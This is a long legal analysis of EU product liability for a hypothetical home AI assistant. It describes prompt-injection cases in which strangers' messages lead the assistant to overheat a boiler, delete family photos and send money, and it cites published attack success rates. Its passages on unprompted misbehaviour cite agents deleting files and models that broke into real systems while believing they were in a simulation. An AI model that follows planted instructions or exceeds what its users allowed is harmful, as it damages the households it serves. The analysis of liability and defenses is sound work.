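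That is a fair reading, but the recital may help the household less than it seems to. It explains why courts should consider what a product learns after the sale, but the parameters of the assistant's model may stay fixed between updates. A court could read "unexpected behaviour" broadly, to cover any model that behaves in ways its maker did not expect, or narrowly, to cover only products that change through use. Even on the broad reading, a recital cannot create liability without a defect. It does prevent A from defending itself by saying that nobody programmed the assistant to overheat the boiler. Prompt injection is also hardly unexpected, since model developers publish how often it succeeds.

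The list also includes cybersecurity. According to Recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective, for example if it does not meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.

The date a court uses to judge the product may matter most for AI. Under the 1985 directive, courts considered what people could expect when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Under the PLD, if the manufacturer retains control after the sale, the relevant date is when the product leaves that control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If the fire happens in 2031 and A can still update the assistant, the court may therefore apply the expectations of 2031, by which time both attacks and defenses will probably have improved.

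For the same reason, A usually cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Article 11 rules out this defense if the defect comes from software under A's control or from a lack of updates needed for safety. According to recital 51, A is not liable if the owner failed to install an update that A had supplied.

Control under the PLD can also outlast the CRA's support period. In 2035, A will no longer have to handle vulnerabilities under the CRA, but it may still have control because it can send an update. A could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an old assistant to withstand new attacks. Under Recital 30, courts should consider the product's expected lifespan, which gives some support to both sides.

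### Never obeying a stranger, or only rarely

Suppose A has closed the dangerous routes it could close, but the assistant still follows planted instructions in one out of a thousand messages that contain them. On a strict view, the product is defective, just as a front-door lock would be if it opened for one in a thousand passers-by. People give an assistant access to their homes on the understanding that it works for them, and they may expect it never to take orders from a stranger.

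The directive's wording supports this view. Article 7 does not mention the cost or difficulty of making a product safer. Recital 32 refers to a legitimate expectation that manufacturers design software "in such a way as to prevent hazardous product behaviour". According to the European Law Institute, Article 7 may mean that the claimant need not show that the developer could have built the software differently. It would be enough that the software poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. This reading suits language models because no one can point to a faulty line of code in them.

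The opposing view is that no software is perfectly safe, so people are entitled only to the level of safety that manufacturers can achieve. Most front-door locks are not defective just because a skilled burglar can pick them. The European Law Institute itself urges caution, arguing that defects are the exception in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. Damage alone does not prove that a product is defective, because the standard is not absolute safety.

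Recital 55 also supports the more lenient view. Its example of a defect is a vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which implies that a product can have a vulnerability and still be safe enough. If every successful injection proved a defect, A would in effect be insuring its customers against such attacks. Supporters of the strict view could answer that liability without fault is meant to provide something like this insurance, since A profits from the product and can spread the cost over all its customers.

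The lenient view seems the better reading of "entitled", but it helps A less than it might seem to. The test applies to the whole assistant, which a manufacturer can make far safer than the model alone, for example by adding a temperature limit to the thermostat. Under Recital 30, products with an especially high risk of harming people also create particularly high expectations, so the acceptable failure rate depends on the possible harm, as it does under the CRA.

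The two views lead to different results mainly when the product cannot perform its function without the danger. Suppose a stranger poses as the family's pharmacy and writes that a patient should double the dose of a medicine. The assistant includes this in its morning summary, and the patient falls ill. A could label the source of the claim or refuse to summarize medical messages, but it could not rule out such errors and still offer useful summaries. The assistant is defective on the strict view, while on the lenient view the court must compare A's precautions with what was possible.

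The European Law Institute expects the debate to continue until the CJEU decides whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or the cost of making it safer. National courts will still have to apply that decision to particular products.

### Hip implants and pacemakers

Two English judgments on artificial hips illustrate such weighing. They applied the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implements the 1985 directive and treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The judgments do not bind courts in the EU. The PLD will not apply in England, although CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement it.

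In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the metal stem of a patient's artificial hip broke about three years after the operation. The judge treated safety as relative, because no effective medical product is free of risk. He held that a court could consider the benefits of the design, whether the manufacturer could have avoided the risk, and at what cost. He also gave weight to the product's compliance with regulatory standards. He concluded that the stem was not defective. An earlier English judgment, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), had held that it was irrelevant whether the risk could have been avoided.

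*Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned more than 300 patients with metal-on-metal hips, who said metal debris from the joints had damaged the surrounding tissue. The judge accepted that avoidability, cost and benefits could be relevant to whether a product is defective. She did not regard the tendency to shed debris as a defect in itself, because all artificial hips shed some. The patients had to show that this hip was materially riskier than people were entitled to expect when it came onto the market, compared with the alternatives of the time, and they failed to do so.

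The approach in *Wilkes* would help the household whose boiler caught fire, because the missing temperature limit was cheap and had little downside for the owner. It would also help A in the pharmacy case. A comparison like the one in *Gee* could help A more broadly, because every assistant on the market follows some planted instructions. But it would not protect everyone, because models differed widely on Gray Swan's benchmark.

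Comparing a product with its rivals works less well when the whole industry sells products with the same flaw. If no manufacturer limited the boiler's temperature, A's assistant would be as safe as its rivals and still not safe enough. Some risk is also easier to accept in medicine. A patient who can hardly walk has a strong reason to accept an imperfect artificial hip, and a surgeon advises on the choice. Few people have as strong a need for software that reads their mail and adjusts their boiler.

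The CJEU dealt more directly with uncertain failure in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had discovered faults that might make some of its pacemakers and implanted defibrillators fail, and health insurers sued over the cost of operations. The court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. It emphasized the patients' vulnerability and the abnormal potential for damage. Recital 30 of the PLD now includes a similar rule for a product from the same series as one already proven defective.

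This ruling shows that a product can be defective because it might fail, even if it has not failed yet. That supports treating a model as defective when it follows planted instructions only some of the time. But the court did not say how high the chance has to be, and it was dealing with devices that keep people alive. The rule on production series adds less for software than for pacemakers, because some of the pacemakers might have been sound, whereas every household with the same version of the assistant has the same weakness. Once one household has proved the defect, others with that version should find it much easier to do so.

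### Warnings and better versions

Under recital 31, a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A therefore could not avoid liability just by printing on the box that the assistant sometimes follows instructions from strangers. Otherwise, A could lower the required level of safety by describing its product's faults.

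Warnings still have some effect, because a court must consider how A presents the product. A specific instruction not to connect the assistant to boilers without a temperature limit might affect which uses are foreseeable. But the instruction would do little to help A if A's advertising showed the assistant running the heating in an ordinary home. The European Law Institute considers the role of warnings not fully settled.

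A household cannot prove a defect just by pointing to a better product. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. Without this rule, every improvement would count against earlier versions, and manufacturers would have a reason to delay improvements. If B releases a more resistant model in 2029, that release alone does not make the old one defective.

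But the words "sole reason" still allow the new model to be used as evidence. It may show that greater resistance was possible, which would matter to a court that considers feasibility. If A could have switched to the new model at little cost but left a known danger in place for a year, the household can argue that A failed to supply an update needed for safety, and not only that a better product exists.

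### What the household has to prove

The household bears the burden of proof but has little information about how the assistant works. Article 9 therefore lets it ask the court to order A to disclose evidence, once it has presented enough to make its claim plausible. It could ask for the assistant's activity records, A's injection tests and the risk assessment A prepared under the CRA. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require A to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the raw evidence were a million lines of logs. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), these disclosure rules are a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

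Article 10 also lets the court presume certain facts unless A rebuts them.

| The court presumes | If | Example from the fire |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | A fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A withholds its injection tests |
| A defect | The household shows a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage | A sold the assistant with a known, exploitable route to the boiler |
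| A defect | The household shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The assistant sets an extreme temperature that nobody in the home asked for |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | An overheated boiler starts a fire |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the household shows that what it has to prove is likely | No one can explain why the model followed this message |

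Recital 46 illustrates an obvious malfunction with a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An assistant that heats a boiler to a dangerous temperature seems similar, since no one would want that. A might object that the assistant did not malfunction, because it followed instructions as its developer had trained it to. That is true of the model, but the product is supposed to follow the household's instructions. Deleting photos is less obviously a malfunction, because people sometimes ask an assistant to do that. As the European Law Institute points out, this presumption requires some prior idea of what the product should never do.

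The presumption for excessively difficult cases seems well suited to AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and claims that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The household does not have to explain how the system's features make proof difficult. But the presumption helps mainly with uncertain facts, such as whether a planted instruction caused the fire. If both sides agree that the assistant follows one planted instruction in a thousand, they are left disputing whether the public has to accept that rate. Better access to evidence will not settle that dispute, because it is largely a value judgment.

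### What a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act means in court

A breach of the CRA can help the household establish a defect. Under Article 7 of the PLD, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Article 10 presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The PLD counts cybersecurity requirements as product safety requirements if they are relevant to safety.

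Only some breaches would trigger the presumption. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is meant to prevent attacks, and an attack on a boiler can burn down a house, so selling the assistant with such a vulnerability should trigger it. A missing entry in the list of software components probably would not, because completing the list would not have prevented the fire. Reporting the first attack to the authorities a day late would also be hard to connect with the damage. If A had failed to warn its customers about the attack and another house had burned down a week later, that failure would be easier to connect with the second fire.

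Recital 46 adds that a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the legally required means to record its operation. A household that had opted out of the records required by the CRA could not use this presumption, because the assistant had the means to keep them.

The PLD also starts to apply about a year before the CRA's main duties. If an assistant is placed on the market between those dates and is not substantially modified later, a household could not base the presumption on the CRA's security requirements. The household could still argue that the assistant lacked the safety people were entitled to expect.

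Complying with the CRA helps A much less than breaching it would hurt A. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than either the law requires or people are entitled to expect, so a product that meets every legal requirement can still be defective. The only defense based on compliance, in Article 11, applies when following the law caused the defect. It does not help A, because nothing in the CRA required A to let messages reach the boiler controls unchecked.

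A court may still treat compliance as evidence in A's favor, as the judge in *Wilkes* did with regulatory standards. How persuasive it is depends on what someone checked. An independent body's test of the thermostat's limit would be good evidence about the boiler, but a general certificate for A's quality control system would show much less. Following a harmonized standard would not create a presumption under the PLD that the product was free of defects.

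Action by the authorities does not decide the case either. A court has to consider a recall, but recital 34 says that a recall should not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. This is sensible, because a manufacturer might otherwise hesitate to recall a dangerous product for fear of losing the lawsuits that followed.

### The home assistant in court

The household has a strong claim over the fire. The household can rely on the missing temperature limit even if the court weighs cost and feasibility, and it can probably rely on the presumptions too. Under Article 13, the stranger's contribution to the damage does not reduce A's liability as manufacturer if the product is defective.

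The claim over the photos is nearly as strong, because A could have kept deleted files recoverable. The €3,000 payment also points to a defect if the assistant could pay a new recipient without asking. Whether the PLD compensates a loss of money alone is a separate matter.

Suppose instead that the assistant, without a stranger's involvement, deleted the only copy of the photos because it mistook them for duplicates. The CRA probably does not treat this as a vulnerability, but the PLD does not require an attacker. Even if people may have to accept that an assistant sometimes misjudges a file, they need not accept that a single mistake permanently destroys the family's photos. The PLD can therefore cover alignment failures that the CRA leaves out, but only after someone has suffered damage.

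It is harder to decide whether an assistant is defective when a user jailbreaks it. If a teenager gets past the restrictions and switches off the heating in midwinter, A should probably have expected something like it, since the directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable behavior of children. If an adult deliberately defeats the safeguards and then follows the drug recipe, a court might find that the public is not entitled to protection against such determined misuse. Even if the assistant were defective, Article 13 would allow the court to reduce or refuse the adult's compensation. An injured bystander would not lose compensation because of the adult's actions, but would still have to show that the assistant was defective.

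### How far the member states have got

Each member state has to write the PLD into national law by 9 December 2026, because the directive does not apply directly. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since finished its law, which the Bundestag passed in October. It covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

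A household in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot sue A under the directive itself, because directives bind states, not private companies. The country's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the PLD as far as they could, and the household might have a claim against the state. By 2028, when A sells its assistant, most of the late countries will probably have implemented the directive.

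National laws differ, although the PLD limits how much they can. The law firm Covington (2025), in a post updated in August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information. Finland's draft limits orders to how the company presents evidence that already exists. The difference could matter in a case about an AI agent, where the most useful document may be a readable account of the input the model received before it acted. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording than the PLD's "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption easier to obtain. The CJEU may eventually have to decide whether the directive permits this.

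## Can a manufacturer escape liability because no one knew how to prevent the harm?

A manufacturer probably cannot escape liability this way if the harm comes from prompt injection. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) excuses a manufacturer only if nobody could have discovered the defect, and this weakness was public knowledge years before Company A sold its first home assistant. Company A could show that nobody knew how to make a language model immune to planted instructions, but that would not be enough. The defense is more likely to succeed when a model causes harm without an attacker, in a way that nobody had seen before or could have found by testing.

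### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Lawyers call the PLD's rule the development risk defense or, as Baird (2026) notes in a survey of national drafts, the "state of the art" defense. The latter term can be confusing because people use it for three different questions.

| Question | Where it matters | Answer for the home assistant in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone have discovered the danger? | The development risk defense in EU law | Yes, prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022 |
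| Was a safer design feasible? | Design defect claims in much of the United States | Yes for the boiler, which needed only a temperature limit, but not for a model that never follows a planted instruction |
| Did the manufacturer follow good current practice? | Regulation and technical standards | It depends on how A tested the assistant, limited its tools and responded to attacks |

The defense depends on whether any test in the world would have exposed the defect, however much testing the manufacturer did. Manufacturer A might test its assistant more thoroughly than any competitor and still have no defense, because its own tests would reveal the danger. A manufacturer that tested nothing could in theory use the defense if no test would have exposed the defect. Much of what A's engineers would want to tell the court about their work would therefore be irrelevant.

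### What the manufacturer has to prove

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The relevant time is when the product was "placed on the market or put into service", or the period in which it was under the manufacturer's control.

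Under Recital 52 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the knowledge that counts is "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", not what the company itself actually knew. Neither the article nor the recital mentions whether anyone could have prevented or repaired the defect.

The development risk defense comes into play only after the household has established that the assistant was defective, and A then bears the burden of proof. The defense is open to software makers. Article 11(2) contains an exclusion for defects that come from software under the manufacturer's control, but it limits only the defense in Article 11(1)(c), that the defect probably arose after the sale. Some lawyers misread the exclusion as covering the development risk defense too. According to the law blog Product Law Perspective, for example, a manufacturer cannot rely on that defense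 if the defect comes from software under its control.

The rule goes back to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 and given to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born there with malformations. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* describes how legislators then disagreed about whether manufacturers should be liable for dangers no one could have discovered. The 1976 draft of the first product liability directive made them liable, but in 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption. As a compromise, the final directive of 1985 included the defense but let each member state remove it.

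### Knowledge that the manufacturer could have found

The leading judgment on the defense is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The United Kingdom had written the defense into its own law in different words, under which a producer escaped liability if makers of similar products "might be expected" not to have discovered the defect. The European Commission argued that this wording turned liability without fault into ordinary negligence, since a company could defend itself by pointing to the usual precautions in its industry.

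The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law in that way. But it also explained that the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge, not on the industry's practices and safety standards or what the particular manufacturer knew. The court presumes that the manufacturer has this knowledge, provided that it was "accessible" when the product went into circulation.

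The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European manufacturer could not be expected to know of it. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has since made such ignorance harder to claim. Knowledge of prompt injection is far more accessible than that finding. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack on his public blog in September 2022, and the companies that sell the leading models write about it in English on their websites.

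### Dangers that everyone knew and nobody could remove

A's main difficulty is that it knew of the danger but could not eliminate it. Courts have dealt with this situation several times in cases about bottles and blood.

In June 1990, a nine-year-old German girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when one of the bottles exploded. Splinters entered her left eye and permanently damaged her sight. The bottler refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour. Its staff inspected them by eye at several points, a machine shone light through the base and the mouth, and a pressure chamber was meant to burst the weak ones. The lower courts dismissed the girl's claim. Experts had testified that the controls were up to date and that no system could catch every hairline crack.

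Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reversed this in *VI ZR 158/94* (1995), holding that people expect bottles without such cracks even if it is technically impossible to find and remove them all. The development risk defense did not help the bottler, because it covers dangers that nobody can recognize, not known dangers that no precaution can avoid. The danger of refilled bottles had long been known and had often come before the courts.

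Austria's Supreme Court (OGH) took a similar view in a case about another mineral water bottle, whose screw cap flew off when someone opened it. According to the summary of *4 Ob 87/97s* (1997), strict liability does not depend on whether the manufacturer could have avoided the defect or discovered it in time.

The blood cases are closer to prompt injection, because nobody could tell which unit was dangerous. In the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), 114 people in England and Wales sued after transfusions infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors had known since the 1970s that donated blood could transmit a hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. No test for the virus itself existed until around the end of 1989, and Britain began routine screening in September 1991. Even then, the first version of the test detected about 90% of donations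 infected with one type of the virus and only about 30% of those infected with other types.

The blood authorities argued that they could not have discovered the infection in the particular bags that harmed the patients. Mr Justice Burton rejected this. He held that the defect was "clearly generic" and that a producer that knows of a danger and continues to supply the product does so at its own risk. The defense protects producers from liability for unknown dangers, but the authorities' reading would have extended it to one they knew about.

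The judge relied partly on Tesauro, who had written that a producer must bear foreseeable risks because it can prepare for them by investing more in research or buying insurance. Insurance does not prevent the harm, so on this argument a producer should pay for harm from a known danger even if it could not have prevented it.

A Dutch court had decided the other way two years earlier. In *Scholten v Sanquin*, a patient received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The donor had caught the virus so recently that the available test could not yet detect it. The Amsterdam court agreed that the blood was defective because, although the blood bank put the risk at one in a million, the public was entitled to expect blood without HIV. But it dismissed the claim, holding that the defense covers dangers that are known but unavoidable.

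The British Institute of International and Comparative Law's case note *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)* considers this result wrong. Burton essentially agreed, although he noted that it was unclear whether anyone had argued the point in Amsterdam. The directive's wording supports the critics, because the legislature could have written "discovered or avoided" if it had wanted to excuse unavoidable defects.

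*Scholten* might not protect A from liability even in a court that followed it. The Dutch court stressed that patients have no alternative to donated blood, and the blood bank had no usable way of finding the infected donation. A could have prevented the fire with a limit in the thermostat, even though it could not have recognized every malicious message. The judgment would help A more in the pharmacy case, in which a stranger's false message about a medicine ends up in a morning summary and no known design rules out the error.

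### Is the defect the weakness or each new attack?

Since the general weakness is so well known, A's best hope is to describe the defect more narrowly. The stranger's message was new, and it may have used a disguise that no published test contained. If every successful attack exposes a separate defect, A can argue each time that nobody could have discovered it.

The text gives some support for this, because two neighboring defenses in Article 11 refer to "the defectiveness that caused the damage", which suggests something specific to the accident. The lawyers for the blood authorities made the same kind of argument from the 1985 directive. An Australian court accepted a similar one in a case about oysters contaminated with hepatitis A. Everyone knew that oysters could carry the virus, but no test could find it in the particular oysters on sale, so the customers lost. But the Australian statute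 referred to "that defect", meaning the one in the goods that did the harm, which is narrower than the European wording.

A could also argue that describing the danger broadly would abolish the defense. Doctors in 1957 knew that medicines can have side effects, so even thalidomide's danger was known if described that broadly. Likewise, everyone knows that software contains errors. The legislature kept the defense in 2024 and must have thought it would sometimes apply, so knowledge of a danger has to mean something more specific.

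That is a good argument against very broad descriptions, but it does not justify describing the defect as narrowly as a single message. It is more sensible to require knowledge specific enough to act on. No one could have worked out from "medicines can have side effects" that thalidomide should be kept away from pregnant women. But if A knows that the assistant may obey instructions in incoming mail and that it controls the boiler, A can work out which tool to restrict, what to test and what to insure against. That knowledge describes a route from outside text to a harmful action, which is also the level of description that works best under the Cyber Resilience Act.

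It also fits the PLD's meaning of "defectiveness", which is a lack of safety in the product itself. The stranger's message is not a feature of A's product. Recital 55 makes the same distinction for a third party who exploits a vulnerability. The vulnerability can make the product defective, while the third party contributes to the damage from outside.

The precedents mostly favor describing the defect by its kind. In the bottle case, nobody could have known about that particular crack, and the court asked only whether people knew that refilled bottles could crack and explode. In the English blood case, doctors recognized the risk well before anyone could test for the virus, and they called the disease "non-A, non-B hepatitis" because they could identify it only by ruling out hepatitis A and B. A knows considerably more about prompt injection than those doctors knew about the virus.

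In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013), a case about a water heater installed under a sink, the BGH later stated in general terms which danger must have been unrecognizable. According to the passage quoted by Burckhardt (2013) in *Kommentar zum BGH-Urteil vom 05.02.2013*, it is the general risk of faults that comes with the chosen design, not the specific fault in the product that did the damage. A's chosen design lets a language model read strangers' messages and operate household devices, and the general risk of that design is prompt injection.

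One passage in the bottle judgment is more helpful to A. The BGH restricted the defense to dangers in a product's design, not faults in individual items, and described these as dangers that "in the current state of technology could not be avoided". A language model's susceptibility is a danger of that kind, since every copy of the model has it. But the court then relied on the official explanation of the German statute, which excludes liability only if the danger was not yet recognizable. Read as a whole, the judgment does not excuse a design danger that the manufacturer knew about. Burton disagreed with limiting the defense to design and thought it could also cover a fault in individual items, as long as its cause was unknown.

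Attacks on an AI product do differ from cracks in a bottle, which a manufacturer could say are always the same sort of fault, but the endless variety of attacks is itself well known. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of twelve published defenses in 2025 by adapting their attacks, and Pant and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that training on past attacks will always miss some. A manufacturer that knows this also knows that there are working attacks it has not seen.

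The harder case is an attack through a route nobody had suspected. Suppose that in 2030 someone steers the assistant with a pattern of electricity meter readings, although no researcher had considered that plain numbers could carry an instruction. A court following the BGH might still call this a risk of letting a model act on outside data. But a court could also reasonably decide that the earlier knowledge about messages did not extend to meter readings. Attacks through unsuspected routes are about the only ones for which the defense might succeed.

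These judgments do not settle the matter for the whole EU. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the Court of Justice did not have to decide how specifically to describe a defect, and the BGH saw no need to ask it. English judgments never bound other European courts, and English law may change as a result of the Law Commission's *Product liability* project, whose consultation runs until 14 January 2027. But the decisions against the manufacturer fit the text and purpose of the defense better than *Scholten* does, and recital 52 of the PLD repeats the Court of Justice's strict view of knowledge.

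### Findings that a laboratory keeps to itself

Suppose company B discovers in 2027 that a certain kind of message defeats its model almost every time, and tells nobody. A buys access to the model, and in 2028 a stranger finds the same trick.

The general weakness was public, so A would probably lose in any event. The secret finding would matter if it concerned an otherwise unknown danger. A could then argue that B's internal report was even less accessible than a journal in Manchuria. The court in *Commission v United Kingdom* did not decide how to treat such findings. It recognized that "accessible" would be difficult to interpret and left that to the national courts.

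The household has a good answer, because Article 11 depends on whether the defect "could be discovered", and B discovered it. If B used methods that other laboratories had, such as an automated attacker trained for a few weeks, its finding shows that existing knowledge was enough to discover the defect. The answer is weaker if B needed a far more capable model that it had not released, because nobody outside B could have repeated the test.

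If the household sues B itself, a court should not let B rely on the same secrecy. Recital 52 sets aside the company's actual knowledge, so B could argue that only accessible knowledge counts and that its own report was not accessible. But an objective standard is meant to stop manufacturers from pleading ignorance, and it would be perverse to let a company escape liability by hiding what it knew. B's knowledge is also direct evidence that discovery was possible. The household could ask for B's test results under the PLD's disclosure rules.

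### What published failure rates do to the defense

Developers now publish how often attacks on their models succeed. A manufacturer that builds on such a model cannot plausibly claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness.

A manufacturer cannot escape liability by claiming that nobody knew how serious a weakness was if known methods could have revealed it. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded less than 3% of the time with one attacker and more than 90% of the time with a stronger one. Suppose that A had launched a product between the two tests. If the public has to accept a 3% failure rate but not a 90% one, A could argue that the defect lies in the higher rate, which nobody had yet measured. That argument fails for the same reason as B's secrecy, because Gray Swan obtained the higher figure with known methods, by training its attacker for longer and on more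 varied attacks.

A developer would gain little by publishing nothing. Knowledge is judged objectively, so one company's silence does not make a weakness undiscoverable as long as other companies and academics keep reporting weaknesses of the same kind.

Publication could even help A slightly on the separate question of whether the assistant is defective at all. Burton accepted that a risk might not make a product defective if it was "fully known and socially acceptable", but he required that the public know of it. He gave no weight to the fact that doctors had long known of the hepatitis risk, because they had not told their patients. A technical report of several hundred pages, read mainly by specialists, would probably not make a risk known to the public either. It would be enough to defeat the development risk defense, which depends on expert knowledge, but it would not change what ordinary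 households are entitled to expect.

### Behavior that nobody has seen before

The defense is most useful to A when no attacker is involved and the assistant does something new. But much unprompted misbehavior is already familiar. Agents are known to delete the wrong files, so A could not use the defense if the assistant deleted the family's photos because it mistook them for duplicates. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems while believing that they were in a simulation, so a company that sells a similar agent in 2028 can hardly claim that the danger was undiscoverable.

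But suppose the assistant works normally for two years, then starts switching off the heating whenever two particular apps are installed together. No one can explain why, and the pipes freeze. The argument that defeated A on prompt injection is weaker here, because although everyone knew that models can behave unexpectedly, that knowledge is too vague to act on, like knowing that medicines have side effects.

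A would still have to prove that nobody could have found the behavior, which is more than proving that nobody had. In the bottle case, the BGH limited development risks to dangers that none of the available scientific and technical means could detect. For software, an obvious means is to run it many times. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of tasks, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs about

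*n* = 3 / *p*

independent tests. A fault that occurs once in ten million tasks requires about 30 million tests. At one cent for each simulated task, that would cost €300,000, which a large company could afford. At once in ten billion tasks, the bill would be €300 million. The directive contains no exception for expensive tests, and Tesauro expected producers to spend more on experiments, but a court might hesitate to call a defect discoverable if no company in the world could realistically have found it.

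The calculation also assumes that the tests include the situation that triggers the fault. If nobody thinks to install the two apps together, even a billion tests will not reveal it. A's defense would be strongest in that case. The household could reply that automated testers can generate millions of unusual combinations, and this reply will become more convincing as such tools improve.

Writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, Izquierdo Grau argues that the defense should disappear for AI or apply only very narrowly, because manufacturers could otherwise use the unpredictability of their own products to avoid paying for the damage. The legislature considered the matter and kept the defense. Izquierdo Grau's concern is reasonable for new behavior, but it goes too far to assume that injured people could not claim at all if the defense applied. Under current law, the defense fails for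 known kinds of misbehavior, including prompt injection.

Even where the defense works, it tends to work only once because, as Burton observed, a producer can no longer use it after accessible information has revealed the problem. If A successfully defends itself against the first household with frozen pipes, every manufacturer will be able to learn about the danger from the published judgment. The first victims therefore go uncompensated, which is the main moral objection to the defense.

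### How long the manufacturer has to keep up

Under the 1985 directive, only the knowledge available when the product went into circulation mattered. Under the PLD, knowledge that becomes available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control also matters, and for a connected assistant that control may last many years.

Suppose A sells an assistant in June 2028, researchers first describe the fault with the two apps in March 2030, and a household's pipes freeze in January 2031. A could rely on what was known in June 2028 under the old rule, but probably not under the PLD, because the defect became discoverable while A could still have sent an update.

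Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so A could argue that it may choose the more favorable one. But recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and letting A choose would make the added reference to that period pointless for the products it was written for. The better reading is that a manufacturer that keeps control of a product has to keep up with research on it.

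Taken literally, the longer period could also be unfair to A. If the pipes had frozen in January 2030, two months before anyone described the fault, A would still have been in control when the description was published. A court would probably consider only what was discoverable up to the time of the damage, since later knowledge could not have prevented it. The right outcome is less clear if the pipes freeze the day after publication. The defect would be discoverable by then, but A would have had no time to write an update. The directive provides no grace period and liability does not depend on fault, so the household would have the better case.

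A manufacturer could end its control by permanently giving up the ability to send updates. Its defence would then depend on what was known at that date. This would be a poor strategy while the Cyber Resilience Act still required security updates, and it would not help the manufacturer avoid liability for prompt injection, which was known from the start.

### When the law itself requires the defect

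A separate defense, in Article 11(1)(d), applies if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Recital 49 uses stricter wording and refers to cases where compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect. A must show that the law left it no way to make a safe product, not just that the assistant met every legal requirement.

For example, a market surveillance authority might order A to disable boiler control at once because of an attack. If A obeys in midwinter and a household's pipes freeze, A can argue that it only did what the law required. That defense would succeed if the order left A no alternative, but not if A could have kept a minimum temperature in the thermostat, because the order did not forbid that.

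The same reasoning applies if a future law obliges assistants to accept messages from competing services. Such a law would require the manufacturer to let the stranger's message reach the model, but not to let the model overheat the boiler. Technical standards are even less likely to help the manufacturer, because following a harmonised standard is voluntary and a manufacturer that follows an unsafe one has usually chosen to do so.

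### Countries that remove or limit the defense

Article 18 lets member states depart from the development risk defense in two ways. They can keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of products, for reasons of public interest, and no further than necessary. A state proposing new rules must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its non-binding opinion.

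Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defense entirely under the 1985 directive, as Burton mentioned in his judgment. Finland's draft law of February 2026 would keep that approach, according to CMS's *Transposition time updates* (2026). Under the old directive, Spain excluded the defense only for food and medicines, and France only for products derived from the human body.

In Germany, licensed medicines fall under a separate strict liability system that has no such defense, as *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* explains. Germany introduced this system in 1976 in response to thalidomide. It does not depend on Article 18, because the PLD leaves intact any special liability system that already existed on 30 July 1985.

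A member state could try to exclude the defense for AI agents. It would have to define AI agents, which is difficult because ordinary programs increasingly contain language models, and explain why the public interest requires the exclusion. Public security would be a plausible reason for agents that control heating, locks or vehicles, but a less plausible one for an assistant that only drafts letters.

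Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the defense among the main points on which national laws are diverging, and warns that claimants may look for the most favorable court. That risk seems limited for this defense, because under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which applies everywhere in the EU except Denmark, a court normally uses the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there. For example, a household in Vienna could not have Finnish law applied by suing in Helsinki.

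The difference between countries would hardly affect the claim over the fire, since A should lose the defense everywhere. It would matter for the frozen pipes, because a household in Finland could recover its loss from A even if nobody in the world could have discovered the fault, while a household in a country that keeps the defense might have to bear the loss itself.

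## Which losses are compensated in the EU, and who pays them?

The household can make company A pay for the fire and, to some extent, for the lost photos, but not for the €3,000. The PLD covers only certain kinds of loss, which do not include money that an assistant sends to a thief. Company B may be liable alongside A, unless it can show that the fault lies in A's design.

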